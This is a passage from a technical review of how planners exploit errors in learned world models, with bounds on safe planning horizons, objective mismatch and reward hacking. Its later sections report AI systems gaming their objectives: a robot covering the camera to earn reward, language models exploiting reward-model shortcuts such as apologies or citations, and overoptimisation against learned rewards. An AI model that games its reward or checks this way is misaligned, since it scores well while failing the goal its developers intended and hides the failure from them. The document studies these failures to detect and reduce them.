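A filter could reject plans that exploit model errors if those plans looked unusual. Tian and colleagues took the problems that CEM had solved at some iteration and tested whether various scores could distinguish later plans that failed from those that still succeeded. They measured this by the probability that a score correctly ranks a random pair of one failure and one success, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

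| Score | Wall | Cube |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted cost | 0.51 | 0.55 |
| Distance from the predicted end state to the training data | 0.47 | 0.46 |
| Best of several other novelty scores | 0.56 | 0.63 |
| Largest planned action | 0.61 | 0.50 |
| Share of actions outside the training range | 0.63 | 0.56 |

Novelty scores are meant to flag inputs unlike the training data. They fail here because they are computed from the predicted future, which the planner has already optimised to resemble the goal. On Wall, the predicted end states of all but one of the failing plans were as close to the training data as a real image would be. The actions are more informative than the predictions, but not enough to identify the failures reliably.

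Another remedy is to clip each action to the range of the training data. On Wall, this raised success from 0.39 to 0.52. On Cube, the adversarial rate stayed at 16 per cent because only 3 per cent of the planned actions were outside that range, and the plans combined ordinary actions into sequences that the model mispredicted. On TwoRoom, clipping cut the adversarial rate from 7 to 1 per cent, but success also fell, from 0.77 to 0.70, so the planner may have lost fewer solutions simply because it found fewer.

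### The round-trip check

Tian and colleagues' remedy is to compare a plan with the model's prediction for it. They trained a small second network on real recordings to estimate the action that led from one latent state to the next. During planning, this network estimates which actions would produce the predicted states. If the plan contains a movement of ten units but the predicted states look like those that normally follow a movement of four, the plan and the prediction don't match.

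The world models in the study predict one state for every five actions, and many different sets of five lead to the same state. Two states therefore can't reveal the single actions, but on these navigation tasks they do reveal the sum. On TwoRoom, the second network explained 96 per cent of the variance in the sums and none of the variance in single actions. The check therefore compares sums. For a plan with H blocks of five actions, it adds a multiple of

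r = (1/H) Σ ‖g(ẑₜ, ẑₜ₊₁) − sₜ‖²

to the predicted cost, where sₜ is the planned sum in block t and g is the network's estimate of it. The check need not identify bad plans with certainty. It works if a bad plan's extra penalty exceeds the advantage that the model wrongly gives it.

| Task and model | Planner | Success alone | Success with the check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wall, DINO-WM | CEM | 0.39 | 0.76 |
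| Wall, DINO-WM | MPPI | 0.24 | 0.55 |
| Wall, JEPA-WM | MPPI | 0.56 | 0.94 |
| Wall, JEPA-WM | CEM | 0.71 | 0.75 |
| Cube, LeWM | CEM | 0.64 | 0.79 |
| Cube, LeWM | MPPI | 0.62 | 0.72 |
| Reacher, LeWM | CEM | 0.37 | 0.41 |

The check added 0.2 to 3.1 per cent to CEM's planning time on Wall and Cube. On Wall it did better than both stopping the search at its best iteration (0.56) and penalising disagreement among five models (0.61). It recovered most of the benefit of corrected data even though its network learned from the uncorrected data.

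The check does not stop exploitation altogether. When Tian and colleagues doubled the search on Wall to 60 iterations, success with the check fell from 0.76 to 0.65. The second network has errors too, and a long enough search may find them. For planners with a low adversarial rate, the check brought no significant gain and may do harm. On PushT with JEPA-WM, for example, success fell from 0.67 to 0.52. Users should therefore measure the adversarial rate before adding the check, and Tian and colleagues suggest using about 50 separate problems to do so.

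### Failures that more search repairs

A planner can also fail because it never tries a good plan. Jia, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Search or Scoring?*, separated the two cases by computing the model's cost for a solution they already knew. If the known solution has a lower cost than every plan the search tried, the planner would have picked it had the search found it, so the search is at fault. If some failing plan has the same cost or lower, the model's prediction or its scoring of outcomes is at fault.

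On PushT, in which a disc pushes a T-shaped block into position, the search caused 29 of 34 failures with DINO-WM and 23 of 28 with JEPA-WM. On Metaworld, a set of simulated robot-arm tasks, it caused none of DINO-WM's 67 failures. The scoring rule was sound there, because it correctly ranked 98 per cent of success-failure pairs by their real outcomes. It correctly ranked only 25 per cent by their predicted outcomes, which is worse than chance and what one would expect if the search had selected for the model's errors.

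More search can lower a plan's predicted cost without making the planner succeed more often. With four times as many samples per iteration, DINO-WM's successes on PushT rose from 62 to 70 out of 96. On Metaworld, the same change lowered the predicted cost on 108 of 112 tasks, but successes fell from 45 to 43. JEPA-WM's successes on Metaworld rose from 27 to 34, though chance could explain the increase.

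Jia and colleagues then kept PushT and the planner the same but made the model less accurate by storing its numbers with fewer bits. The share of DINO-WM's failures due to wrong predictions rose from 22 per cent at full precision to 80 per cent at 6 bits and 100 per cent at 3 bits. The same search can therefore be harmless with one model but harmful with another whose errors are large compared with the real differences between plans.

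Their results on Wall seem to contradict those of Tian and colleagues, since the search caused 19 of 25 failures with DINO-WM. The studies used different problems and planner settings, and perhaps different versions of the model. Knowing only that a planner used DINO-WM on Wall is evidently not enough to predict whether it will exploit model errors.

*Measuring the Planner in Latent World Model Evaluation* (Yin, Xie and colleagues, 2026) attributes at least 55 per cent of the failures in standard tests to the planner. The usual versions of CEM choose each action independently, although the models read actions in blocks of five and the training actions change little within a block. Independent choices partly cancel out, so the search rarely tries a strong, steady movement. When Yin and colleagues had the planner choose one action per block and repeat it, failures fell from 135 to 61 in 1,188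 episodes, with no change to the models. Some of the failures attributed to the planner may still involve exploitation, because the 55 per cent includes any overrated plan that a different planner would have avoided.

With repeated actions, another planner in their tests also solved more problems on Wall and PointMaze, but its successes on PushT fell from 52 to 34 out of 96. It returned the single sequence with the best predicted cost, whereas CEM returns the average of its elites. On 24 PushT tasks, 35 per cent of its planned movements were outside the range of the training data, compared with 0.7 per cent for CEM with the same repeated actions. The median cost of the states it reached was 0.535, four times the predicted 0.132. For CEM, the median was 0.081, close to the predicted 0.075. Averaging the elites seems to cancel many of the extreme actions that the single best-scoring sequence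 depends on.

### Replanning and training in imagination

An agent that replans can recover from a bad plan, because each new search starts from the state it actually reached. In Zhang and Li's tests with JEPA-WM, replanning raised success from 77 to 91 per cent on PointMaze and from 74 to 88 per cent on Wall, but made hardly any difference on PushT. Standard tests usually include replanning, which can hide exploitation. The usual test on Wall also stops each search after ten iterations, just before the plans get worse. Under those conditions, Tian and colleagues found that the success rate by the second plan was 88 per cent without the check and 89 per cent with it. On Cube, the success rate was 70 per cent with replanning alone and 81 per cent with the check added.

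Replanning can also make exploitation worse. Boney and colleagues note that a planner often starts each new search from its previous solution, so the optimisation in effect continues for many more iterations. In Half-cheetah, a simulated running task, penalising unfamiliar plans raised the average return with CEM from about 10,960 to 12,970, although the results varied widely. When the search followed the model's gradient instead, the agent failed completely without the penalty. In Cartpole, where the agent only has to balance a pole, neither search exploited the model and the penalty made no noticeable difference. The model was already accurate there, and the planner had few actions to combine.

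Agents can also learn a policy inside the model, as Ha and Schmidhuber's controller did, and the best of these agents do well in the real environment. Even that early controller survived for 1,092 steps in the game, well above the 750 needed. *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (2023) reports that the third version of Dreamer, an agent that learns from imagined rollouts, handled more than 150 tasks with the same settings and was the first algorithm to collect diamonds in Minecraft from scratch. An agent that learns from scratch keeps adding its own experience to the model's training data, so if its policy comes to rely on a model error, its next real attempts are likely to expose the error.

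The fourth version of Dreamer, described in *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models* (2025), first learned to imitate recorded Minecraft play and then improved its policy inside the world model. In the actual game, the improved policy succeeded more often and reached its goals faster than the imitating one, with larger gains on harder goals. If the extra training had mostly exploited the model's errors, the policy should have done worse in the game, especially on long tasks, where errors have more time to build up. Starting from imitation probably helped by keeping the policy close to situations in the recordings.

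## How much model error a planner can tolerate

The oldest result puts an upper limit on the damage that errors in a learned model can do to a plan, based on the size of those errors and how far ahead the planner looks. Newer theorems show that a planner can still make some wrong choices no matter how accurate the model is, and they give a planning horizon within which those mistakes stay small.

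### The simulation lemma

In *Near-Optimal Reinforcement Learning in Polynomial Time*, Kearns and Singh (2002) compared an environment with a model in which every transition probability and every average reward is within α of the true one. By their simulation lemma, every policy earns nearly the same return in the model as in the environment if α is small enough. To keep the difference below ε, they required α to be on the order of (ε/(NTG))², where N is the number of states, T the number of steps and G the largest possible return over those steps.

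Later versions drop the number of states by measuring error differently. For each state and action, take the share of probability that the model puts on the wrong next states, which is called the total variation distance. Let δ be the largest such share over all states and actions. Suppose also that each reward lies between 0 and 1, that the model has the rewards right, and that a reward t steps ahead counts for γᵗ of its value, with γ below 1. These weights add up to h = 1/(1 − γ), the effective horizon, which is also the largest possible return. The lemma then says that for every policy π

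|J(π) − Ĵ(π)| ≤ h(h − 1)δ,

where J is the return in the world and Ĵ the return in the model. The limit grows roughly with the square of the horizon, because a longer plan has more steps at which the model can go wrong and more rewards that each mistake can spoil.

For long horizons this limit is far too generous. With δ = 0.01 and h = 1,000 it allows an error of 9,990, although no return can exceed 1,000. Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, traced the excess to the usual proof, which adds a fresh δ of misplaced probability at every step until the total exceeds all the probability there is. They tracked the part of the probability on which model and world still agree. At least 1 − δ of it survives each step, so at least (1 − δ)ᵗ is left after t steps, and the limit becomes

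B = h(h − 1)δ / (1 + (h − 1)δ).

In the example, B is 909. Lobel and Parr also constructed two environments that differ by exactly B, so nobody can lower the limit without knowing more about the model than its worst error. *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* (2026) concludes that further gains must come from how engineers train the model.

A planner can therefore lose at most 2B, because at worst the model underestimates the best policy's value by B and overestimates the chosen policy's value by B.

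### When a model reverses a ranking

Planners need the right order of policies more than the right returns. Bhamidipaty and colleagues (2026), in *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable*, therefore call a model exploitable if there are two policies π and π′ with

J(π) > J(π′) and Ĵ(π′) > Ĵ(π).

Two policies are reversed when the first earns more reward in the world and the second earns more in the model. This definition involves only the model and the world, not a planner, so it is weaker than the previous section's definition of model exploitation. It copies Skalse and colleagues' 2022 definition of reward hacking, and any such reversal can be restated as the effect of a wrong reward.

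Bhamidipaty and colleagues prove that a model is exploitable whenever five premises hold:

1. The environment has finitely many states, all reachable, and finitely many actions, at least two.
2. Model and world differ only in their transition probabilities. Rewards, discounting and starting states are the same.
3. Neither is trivial, meaning that in each of them some policies earn more than others.
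4. They are not equivalent, meaning that they do not put all the policies in the same order, ties included.
5. The set of policies contains an open subset. A policy here is a table with a probability for each action in each state, and the set must include some policy that gives every action a chance, together with all policies whose tables are close enough to it.

The fourth premise does not assume the conclusion, because a model could differ from the world without ever ranking two policies backwards. Its only errors would be to predict the same return for two policies when one is actually better. Such a model would be coarse but safe, and the theorem rules it out under the other premises.

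The proof uses the gradients of the real return and the predicted return. At any policy, each gradient is the change to the table that raises that return fastest. Suppose the real return's gradient is (1, 0) and the predicted return's is (1, 1). A small step in the direction (1, −2) then raises the real return and lowers the predicted one by the same amount. A policy slightly forward along that line and another slightly back form a reversed pair. Gradients that point in opposite directions also produce a reversed pair.

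In the remaining case, the two gradients point the same way throughout the open subset, so real and predicted returns rise and fall together there. With finitely many states, each return is a ratio of two polynomials in the action probabilities, so a relation between their gradients that holds throughout a small region extends to the whole space. Real and predicted returns would then rank all policies identically, which the fourth premise excludes.

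### Why nearly optimal policies do not escape

Reversals also occur among the good policies a planner would consider. Rigidity means that a disagreement anywhere forces a reversal inside every open region, however small. The policies within some margin of the best return contain such a region, because adding a little randomness to the best policy keeps it inside the margin, along with all policies close enough to the randomized one. Bhamidipaty and colleagues show that the same holds for policies that are nearly deterministic.

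These reversals can do little harm, though. If two policies both have real returns within 0.1 of the best, choosing the worse one lowers the return by at most 0.1. But a planner can identify only the policies that are nearly optimal in the model, and those may be far from optimal in the world.

The gradients also show that a good model mainly reverses the ranking of policies whose returns are close. If the two gradients are equally steep and 10 degrees apart, any direction that raises one return and lowers the other changes at least one of them at no more than about 9 per cent of its maximum rate. An open set of policies always contains pairs with almost equal returns, so no level of accuracy short of equivalence removes every reversal.

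### A safe planning horizon

Since small reversals may not matter, Bhamidipaty and colleagues add a tolerance. A model is ε-exploitable if some pair of policies is reversed and both gaps, the real one and the predicted one, exceed ε. For such a pair, the errors on the two policies must add up to more than 2ε, so at least one of them exceeds ε. The simulation lemma excludes this when B is at most ε. Setting B equal to ε and solving for h gives the safe horizon

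H(ε, δ) = [(1 + ε) + √((1 − ε)² + 4ε/δ)] / 2.

If the effective horizon is H or shorter, no reversal larger than the tolerance ε can occur. When ε = 1, the formula for H reduces to 1 + 1/√δ, where δ is the model error, so an error of 0.01 allows an effective horizon of 11 steps and an error of 0.0001 allows 101. A simpler and slightly stricter rule is to keep the effective horizon below √(ε/δ).

A simple example shows where the limit comes from. A machine earns one point per step until it breaks for good. Setting A never breaks it, and setting B breaks it with a probability of 1 per cent per step, but the model swaps the two settings. At an effective horizon of 11, always using A earns 11 points in the world and 10 in the model, while always using B earns 10 in the world and 11 in the model. The gap between world and model is 1 point in both cases. At a horizon of 101, the same model error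 produces gaps of 50.5 points.

A fixed tolerance becomes stricter as the horizon grows, because the largest possible return grows with it. One point is 9 per cent of that return at a horizon of 11 and 1 per cent at a horizon of 101. If the tolerance is instead a fixed share of the largest return, the same bound gives a horizon that grows almost in proportion to 1/δ.

| Worst model error δ | Safe horizon, tolerance of 1 point | Safe horizon, tolerance of 10% of the largest return |
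|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 4.2 | 2.1 |
| 0.01 | 11 | 12 |
| 0.001 | 33 | 112 |
| 0.0001 | 101 | 1,112 |

The safe horizon does not limit how much a planner can lose. Suppose one option never breaks the machine and another breaks it with a probability just under 2 per cent, while the model puts the first at 1 per cent and the second slightly lower. The model's error is still 0.01. At a horizon of 11, the planner narrowly prefers the second option and loses about 1.8 points, but the pair does not count as a reversal of size 1 because the predicted gap is almost zero. The most the planner can lose is 2B, which is 2 points here.

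### How far the results reach

The exploitability theorem shows that a reversed pair of policies exists, but an observer can't use it to predict which policies are reversed, by how much, or whether a search would find them. In the paper's three-state examples, with an effective horizon of 10, a model with a worst error of 0.81 had a largest reversal of 0.66, while one with a smaller worst error of 0.64 had a largest reversal of 4.35. The tight bound allowed reversals of up to 8.79 and 8.52 respectively. Another model mixed 30 per cent of pure chance into every true transition probability and still ranked the example's policies correctly, although they differed in only a single number.

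Many planners also work with sets of policies that the theorem does not cover. A search over 300 action sequences, for example, compares finitely many options. If a model's error in each option's value never exceeds B, it correctly orders any two options whose true values differ by more than 2B. If there are no ties, a sufficiently accurate model orders them all correctly. Bhamidipaty and colleagues write that exploitation persists even in finite sets, but their counterexample consists of three policies that every model ranks correctly. It shows that some finite sets have no model that differs from the world in a safe way. The theorem may also not cover policies computed by a network, since a network with fewer parameters than the full table cannot produce every nearby table. The gradient argument still applies to such a network wherever the two gradients with respect to its parameters point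 in different directions.

A larger gap is that the theorem does not cover continuous states, where total variation is a harsh measure. If a block stops at 10.00 centimetres and the model predicts 10.01 with certainty, all the predicted probability is in the wrong place, so δ is 1 and the safe horizon for a tolerance of 1 is two steps. The measure also counts errors that have no effect. A model that always gets a block's colour wrong has a δ of 1, even if colour affects neither what the robot does nor its reward. *Dual-Frontier* (Zhu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) proves that an arbitrarily small error can reverse the ranking of two actions, and that the largest possible error can leave every policy's predicted return exact.

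Engineers usually cannot measure the worst error over all states and actions. They can measure the average error on recorded data, and *A Survey on Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2022) describes a version of the lemma that uses this average. It adds a term for how far the policy departs from the one that collected the data, and planning tends to increase that distance. Zhu and colleagues instead weight the error by the states and actions that a policy visits in the world. If the model predicts that one policy will outperform another by more than the sum of their error limits, it is in fact better. Computing those limits requires evidence about the world along both policies' paths.

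Errors that two policies share do not affect their order, just as shared errors do not contribute to the optimiser's curse. Ariq and Ahmad (2026), in *World Models Need Not Be Right to Rank Policies Right*, tested how much this helps, using 45 policies for a simulated running cheetah and 45 for a walking figure. Over 500 steps, far longer than any horizon the formula would support, their model ordered about 98 per cent of the cheetah pairs and 90 per cent of the walker pairs correctly. They then trained ten policies per task further inside the fixed model. Real returns fell by an average of 22 points for the cheetah and 29 for the walker, and 30 and 20 per cent of the rankings were reversed. But predicted returns did not rise on average, so much of the training failed to improve the policies even inside the model. The losses are therefore poor evidence that the search had found errors that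 made policies look better than they were.

### How accurate a capable agent's knowledge must be

The simulation lemma starts from a model's accuracy and derives how well a planner will do. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, reason in the opposite direction. They consider an agent that can pursue any goal made of up to n subgoals in sequence, and whose chance of success is always at least 1 − f times the best possible. Anyone who can query the agent's choices can then estimate every transition probability P in its environment with an error of at most

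√(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − f))).

The method is to offer the agent a bet. Suppose it must push a block 100 times, and its first action can commit it to either at most k left turns or more than k. A competent agent chooses whichever is more likely. If its choice switches near k = 70, the block turns left about 70 per cent of the time. This works even if the agent has no separate predictive network, because the information is in its policy.

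For an agent that handles 101 subgoals with f = 0.1, the limit on error is 0.075 for an event with even odds. For an event with a probability of 0.01, the limit is 0.015, so the agent could treat a rare breakdown as impossible and still meet the standard. Richens and colleagues draw the same conclusion about rare transitions in general. We can therefore tell from an agent's broad competence where its knowledge may still be wrong, but not in which direction. These limits are also far looser than the safe horizon requires. By the same formula, an agent would have to handle goals with about 56 million subgoals to guarantee an error of at most 0.0001 on an event with even odds.

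The theorem does not apply to an agent that optimizes only for the next step. Richens and colleagues prove that such an agent can choose optimally without its choices revealing anything about the transition probabilities. In an experiment with 20 states and five actions, they trained agents that failed completely at some goals, which violates the theorem's assumptions. The average error of the recovered model still fell roughly as 1/√n as the agents mastered longer goals.

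*What Capable Agents Must Know* (Nayebi, 2026) uses the average failure rate over the test goals instead of the worst one. The resulting limit on model error includes a term that is at least as large as that average and does not shrink as goals get longer. An agent that falls short by 5 per cent on average may therefore keep errors of about that size.

The original theorem also assumes that the agent sees the full state and never acts at random. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) removes both assumptions for agents with f below one half, but only for goals stated in terms of the true states. An agent whose goals refer only to what it observes can be optimal without knowing the hidden dynamics. For example, a robot whose goals concern only how a block looks may never need to learn which end is heavy, unless the weight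 changes what its camera will show.

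## Wrong models, wrong losses and wrong rewards

A planner that searches well can still choose badly if its model predicts the wrong outcome, the training loss favoured the wrong model, or the reward describes the wrong goal. The block-pushing robot can have any one of these faults without the others.

Suppose the engineers recorded pushes only on a dry table, and the table is now wet. The model predicts that a firm push will move the block to the painted mark, but the block slides past it. The loss and the reward are fine, and recordings on a wet table would correct the model.

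Now suppose the recordings cover every condition, but a curtain moves behind the table and the network is too small to predict the whole camera image. One version of the network predicts the curtain correctly but misplaces the block, getting 100 pixels wrong. Another places the block correctly but gets 500 pixels of curtain wrong. If the loss counts wrong pixels, training selects the first version, even with more recordings, although only the second is useful for choosing a push.

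Finally, suppose the model is perfect, but the robot earns its point whenever the camera can't see the mark. Holding the gripper in front of the lens earns the point too. The model predicts this correctly, and the planner chooses it. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) mentions a robot that tricked a learned reward model by placing itself between the camera and the object it had to grasp.

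### Accurate models and poor control

Engineers usually train a world model to maximise its likelihood, the probability it gives to the recorded next states, and then use it to maximise reward:

training: maximise Σ log p(s′ᵢ | sᵢ, aᵢ)

control: maximise E[Σ r(sₜ, aₜ)].

In *Objective Mismatch in Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2020), Lambert, Amos and colleagues called the difference between these aims objective mismatch. To measure it, they trained 1,000 models of Cartpole and 2,400 of Half-cheetah, and averaged the reward a planner earned with each over ten trials. The table shows how well likelihood correlated with reward.

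| Data used to compute likelihood | Cartpole | Half-cheetah |
|---|---|---|
| Successful expert attempts | 0.59 | 0.07 |
| Attempts by the learning agent | 0.34 | 0.46 |
| Points spread over all states and actions | −0.06 | 0.19 |

Even the highest of these correlations accounts for only 35 per cent of the variance in reward. The 0.07 is a poor summary because the Half-cheetah models fell into two groups, depending on whether the planner had hit an early failure it couldn't recover from. The correlations in the bottom row are low because a planner visits only a small part of the space, so accuracy elsewhere raises the likelihood without helping control.

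Lambert and colleagues also took a Cartpole model that earned a reward of 176 and searched for small changes to its last layer, about 1 per cent of its parameters, that would lower the reward without lowering the likelihood. The reward fell to 98 while the likelihood rose slightly. This proves that a model can have a high likelihood and still earn a low reward, but not that ordinary training often produces such a model. In *GroundedDream* (2026), two robot world models overestimated success most for the weakest policies, which made policies look more alike than they were. *GroundedDream* concludes that low error per step does not guarantee a correct ranking of policies.

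One remedy is to change the loss. Lambert and colleagues weighted each training example by how close it was to the best known sequence of states and actions, and the planner then needed less data to balance the pole. But engineers rarely know the best sequence in advance. Performance also dropped when the data was too close to that sequence, because the planner sometimes strayed from it and the model had learned nothing about how to return to it.

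Eysenbach and colleagues trained the model and the policy on a single objective. It combines the logarithm of the reward with a penalty for transitions that are more likely in the model than in the world, and it never exceeds the logarithm of the real expected return. The model that maximises this objective is inaccurate by design. If a push leads to a return of 3 or 1 with equal probability, the best model gives the higher return a probability of 75 per cent, so it predicts an average of 2.5 instead of 2. In this one-step case, the penalty exactly cancels this optimism. In harder control tasks, where the agent still had to explore, the penalty hurt performance.

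### Models that only have to get the value right

Grimm and colleagues' value equivalence principle of 2020 drops the aim of predicting the next state. As *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* describes it, two models are equivalent if they produce identical Bellman updates. Such an update computes the value of an action as its immediate reward plus the discounted average value of the next state. A model with the right rewards therefore has to satisfy

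Σ P̂(s′ | s, a) v(s′) = Σ P(s′ | s, a) v(s′)

for every state, every action and every value function v in a chosen set, where P̂ gives the model's probabilities and P the true ones.

A model can then discard whatever doesn't affect value, such as the colour of the robot's blocks. It may also predict things that never happen. If a push is equally likely to end at a spot worth 0.2 or one worth 0.8, the model may predict with certainty that it will end at a third spot worth 0.5.

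Anyone who knows the chosen value functions can work out which errors the condition allows. With a new goal, the three spots may have quite different values, and the same prediction can then mislead a planner. A larger set of value functions allows fewer errors, and if the set contains every function of the state, only the true probabilities satisfy the condition.

Engineers still need a loss that leads to such a model. In *A Note on Loss Functions and Error Compounding in Model-based Reinforcement Learning*, Jiang (2024) examines a simplified form of the loss behind MuZero, a program that uses a learned model to plan in board games and Atari games. This loss scores only the rewards the model predicts when it starts from a recorded state and replays the recorded actions. Jiang gives two counterexamples.

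In one example, the agent moves at random to state A or state C and then goes left or right. Left earns 1 point in A and nothing in C, and right does the reverse. A wrong model always predicts a state B, where either action earns half a point. If the recorded actions were random, this model is always off by half a point, so its squared error is 0.25. The true model samples A or C independently of the recording, so it is off by a full point half the time and its mean squared error is 0.5. For the same reason, an ideal single weather run has a larger squared error than the ideal mean.

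Averaging many samples before scoring would only produce a tie at 0.25. Yet the wrong model predicts half a point for the best policy, which looks at the state before acting and always earns 1 point.

The environment in the other counterexample is deterministic. Suppose the agent moves left or right 20 times and earns 1 point if its last move is left. A wrong model predicts the correct rewards, except that it predicts 100 points for moving right all 20 times. Random play produces that sequence about once in a million attempts, so 10,000 recordings of random play would almost certainly miss the error. A planner using the model would choose that sequence and earn nothing. A loss that scored predicted states could expose the error much sooner, because the wrong model predicts states that never occur.

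Jiang cites work that may justify the loss for linear systems with Gaussian noise, and doesn't conclude that it always fails. An alternative is to score a model on how well it predicts its own description of the world's next state. But training then also determines what the model has to predict, so it can lower the loss by leaving random features out of the description, even if later events depend on them.

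### Plausible videos and poor decisions

Video generators are trained to produce realistic images, but a planner needs them to predict the results of actions. *Plausible Videos Can Lead to Poor Decisions* (Kim, Santacatterina and colleagues, 2026) describes a search for a way to tell when to trust an action chosen with a video model. The model generated a video for each possible action, and the planner favoured actions that had good predicted results and were not too rare in the training data. The researchers measured regret, which is 0 for the best available action and averages 1 for a random one.

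Their test, which they call a certificate, compares the planner π with a rule that always takes some action b:

C_b = (û_π − û_b) − ε‖α_b − α_π‖.

Here û_π and û_b are the model's average predicted results, and ε is its prediction error, estimated on held-out recordings. The weight α is the probability that a rule takes an action divided by that action's frequency in the training data. The expression in brackets is the planner's predicted advantage over b. The rest is an allowance for model error, and it grows when the two rules differ on actions that are rare in the data. A model passes if C_b stays above a small negative tolerance for every b. A similar formula tests single decisions.

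In a simulated task where a robot pushes blocks across a table, the 22 per cent of decisions that passed had an average regret of 0.06, against 0.38 for the rest. Selecting the same share of decisions by PSNR, a standard measure of how closely a video's pixels match the real recording, gave an average regret of 0.49, against 0.26 for the rest. Higher PSNR therefore went with higher regret overall, but probably only because the researchers pooled models with different training data. Within a single model, PSNR was unrelated to regret. The certificate's correlation with regret also weakened, from −0.67 overall to −0.40 within a single model, but it stayed negative for every model.

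The certificate passed only 37 per cent of decisions even with the most varied training data, where regret was already near zero, so failing it is weak evidence that a decision is bad.

Kim and colleagues then built a repair procedure, CURE, that uses the certificate to choose among three fixes: giving rare actions more weight in the loss, generating more videos per action, or recording new data. In the training data, the robot usually took a default action, and the researchers varied how often it took a different action. The table gives the average regret over four tasks.

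| Method | Other actions in 0.5% of recordings | 5% | 25% |
|---|---|---|---|
| No fix | 0.69 | 0.26 | 0.13 |
| New loss weights only | 0.63 | 0.25 | 0.17 |
| More videos only | 0.65 | 0.24 | 0.12 |
| New recordings only | 0.44 | 0.26 | 0.13 |
| Cautious choice using ten models | 0.43 | 0.24 | 0.13 |
| CURE | 0.39 | 0.18 | 0.11 |

The block-pushing results distinguish errors caused by a faulty loss from errors caused by missing data. When 5 per cent of recordings showed actions other than the default, changing the loss weights cut regret from 0.25 to 0.17, and weighting the actions that the planner favoured cut it to 0.14. At 0.5 per cent, neither change helped, although new weights helped on two other tasks. Adding 300 recordings of the missing actions cut regret from 0.73 to 0.29. Spreading 300 recordings evenly over all actions cut it to 0.31, so most of the gain came from recording anything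 other than the default action.

### Rewards that describe the wrong goal

Reward hacking means scoring well on a stated objective while doing worse on the intended one. Skalse and colleagues call a stated reward and a true reward hackable if one policy can score higher than another on the stated reward but lower on the true reward. Their example is a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 point under the true reward.

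If the stated reward leaves out the kitchen, no two sets of rooms swap places in the ranking, so the omission is harmless. If it also leaves out the bedroom, cleaning only the attic scores higher than cleaning the other two rooms, although its true value is half as much. Rounding can be harmful too. A reward of 1 point per room is safe when the attic, bedroom and kitchen are truly worth 1, 1.5 and 2 points. If the kitchen is worth 3 instead, the robot will wrongly rank cleaning the attic and bedroom above cleaning the kitchen.

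The safe cases depend on the robot having only a few policies to choose from. Suppose the stated reward leaves out only the kitchen, but the robot may also act at random. Cleaning the attic half the time then has a stated value of 0.5 and a true value of 0.5. Cleaning the attic 40 per cent of the time and always cleaning the kitchen has a stated value of 0.4 and a true value of 1.4, so the stated reward ranks the better policy lower. Skalse and colleagues prove that when all random policies are available, a stated reward is safe only if it ranks every policy exactly as the true reward does, or if one of the two rewards gives all policies the same value.

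### From a wrong model to a wrong reward

*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* proves that every case of model exploitation yields a case of reward hacking. Let F^π(s, a) be the discounted number of times that policy π is expected to take action a in state s in the real world. The return is then the sum of R(s, a)F^π(s, a) over all states and actions. Suppose that π is better in the world but the model ranks π′ higher. Define a new reward as the difference in these counts,

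R′ = F^π′ − F^π.

In the real world, the return of π′ under R′ exceeds that of π by

Σ (F^π′ − F^π)²,

which is positive. The true reward ranks π higher and R′ ranks π′ higher, so the two rewards are hackable.

The proof is correct but shows little about models, because R′ doesn't depend on the model's predictions. The same construction works for any two policies with different returns, even if the model ranks them correctly.

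A more informative translation comes from the identity that Jiang uses to prove the simulation lemma. A policy's return in the model equals the return it would earn in the real world if each action also earned a bonus of

γ Σ (P̂(s′ | s, a) − P(s′ | s, a)) V̂^π(s′),

where V̂^π(s′) is the return that the model predicts from s′ onwards. On the wet table, the firm push gets a bonus of almost a full point, because the model expects the block to stop on the mark. A wrong model thus acts like a reward for going where it is too optimistic. But V̂^π changes with the policy, so the bonus does too, and in general no single wrong reward reproduces a model's errors for all policies.

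The converse is false. Suppose the true reward gives a point for pressing a left button and the stated reward gives a point for pressing a right button, whatever happens next. These two rewards are hackable, but what happens next doesn't affect any return, so every world model ranks all policies correctly and none is exploitable.

### Optimising a learned reward

Developers often train language models with a reward model, a network trained to predict which of two answers people prefer. Training too hard against this network is called overoptimisation. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) describes a reward model that had learned to give high scores to answers containing apologies, a shortcut like those in video models.

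Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton measured overoptimisation in 2023. They found that the true reward at first rises with the square root of K, a measure of how far training has moved the language model from its starting point, and then declines. In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026), Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias measured how the peak depends on the amount of data. They used a reward model with 70 billion parameters in place of human judges, and trained smaller networks on 600 to 300,000 of its comparisons. For each of 128 new prompts, they took as many as 8,192 answers and selected the one that a small network scored highest.

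The peak true reward grew roughly as √log M, where M is the number of comparisons. The researchers also proved an upper limit of the same form for a simplified setting:

gain ≤ σ√(2 min{K, ln(1 + 2pM)}),

where σ is the spread of the true rewards and p is the share of all answers that are relevant to a given prompt. If p is 1, going from 600 to 300,000 comparisons raises the limit set by the data by only 37 per cent. The slow growth is better established than the exact formula, since for the smallest network log M fitted almost as well as its square root.

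Overoptimisation doesn't always reduce true performance. *Better Call Reward* (2026) describes a legal language model rewarded for surface features such as citations. The stated reward rose from −0.5 to 1.7 while the true reward stayed near zero. *CriticHack* (2026) reports robots that succeeded more often even as one kind of failure became more common, so the overall success rate alone would have hidden the problem.

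World models can produce the same rise and fall, as in Tian and colleagues' longer searches on Wall. Training a policy inside a flawed model can still help. In *HaWMPO* (2026), 200 training steps in a fixed world model raised a robot policy's average success rate from 48.7 to 56.8 per cent with an existing method. The rate rose to 63.7 per cent when the researchers penalised unrealistic rollouts. The comparison stops at 200 steps, so it doesn't show when a decline would begin.

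Whether optimisation eventually does harm depends on how common extreme errors are. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) treats the optimised score as the true goal plus an error. If extreme values are more common in the goal than in the error, strong optimisation remains useful. As extreme errors become relatively more common, strong optimisation becomes useless and then harmful. The same reasoning applies whether the error comes from a wrong model or a wrong reward.

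### What a correct reward can fix

Model exploitation and reward hacking are the same selection problem, but they leave different evidence. An agent that exploits a wrong model earns less than the model predicted, so its engineers can find the problem by comparing predicted with actual returns. When the robot hacks its reward by covering the lens, it earns exactly the point that the model predicted, so only someone who knows the intended goal can see that anything is wrong.

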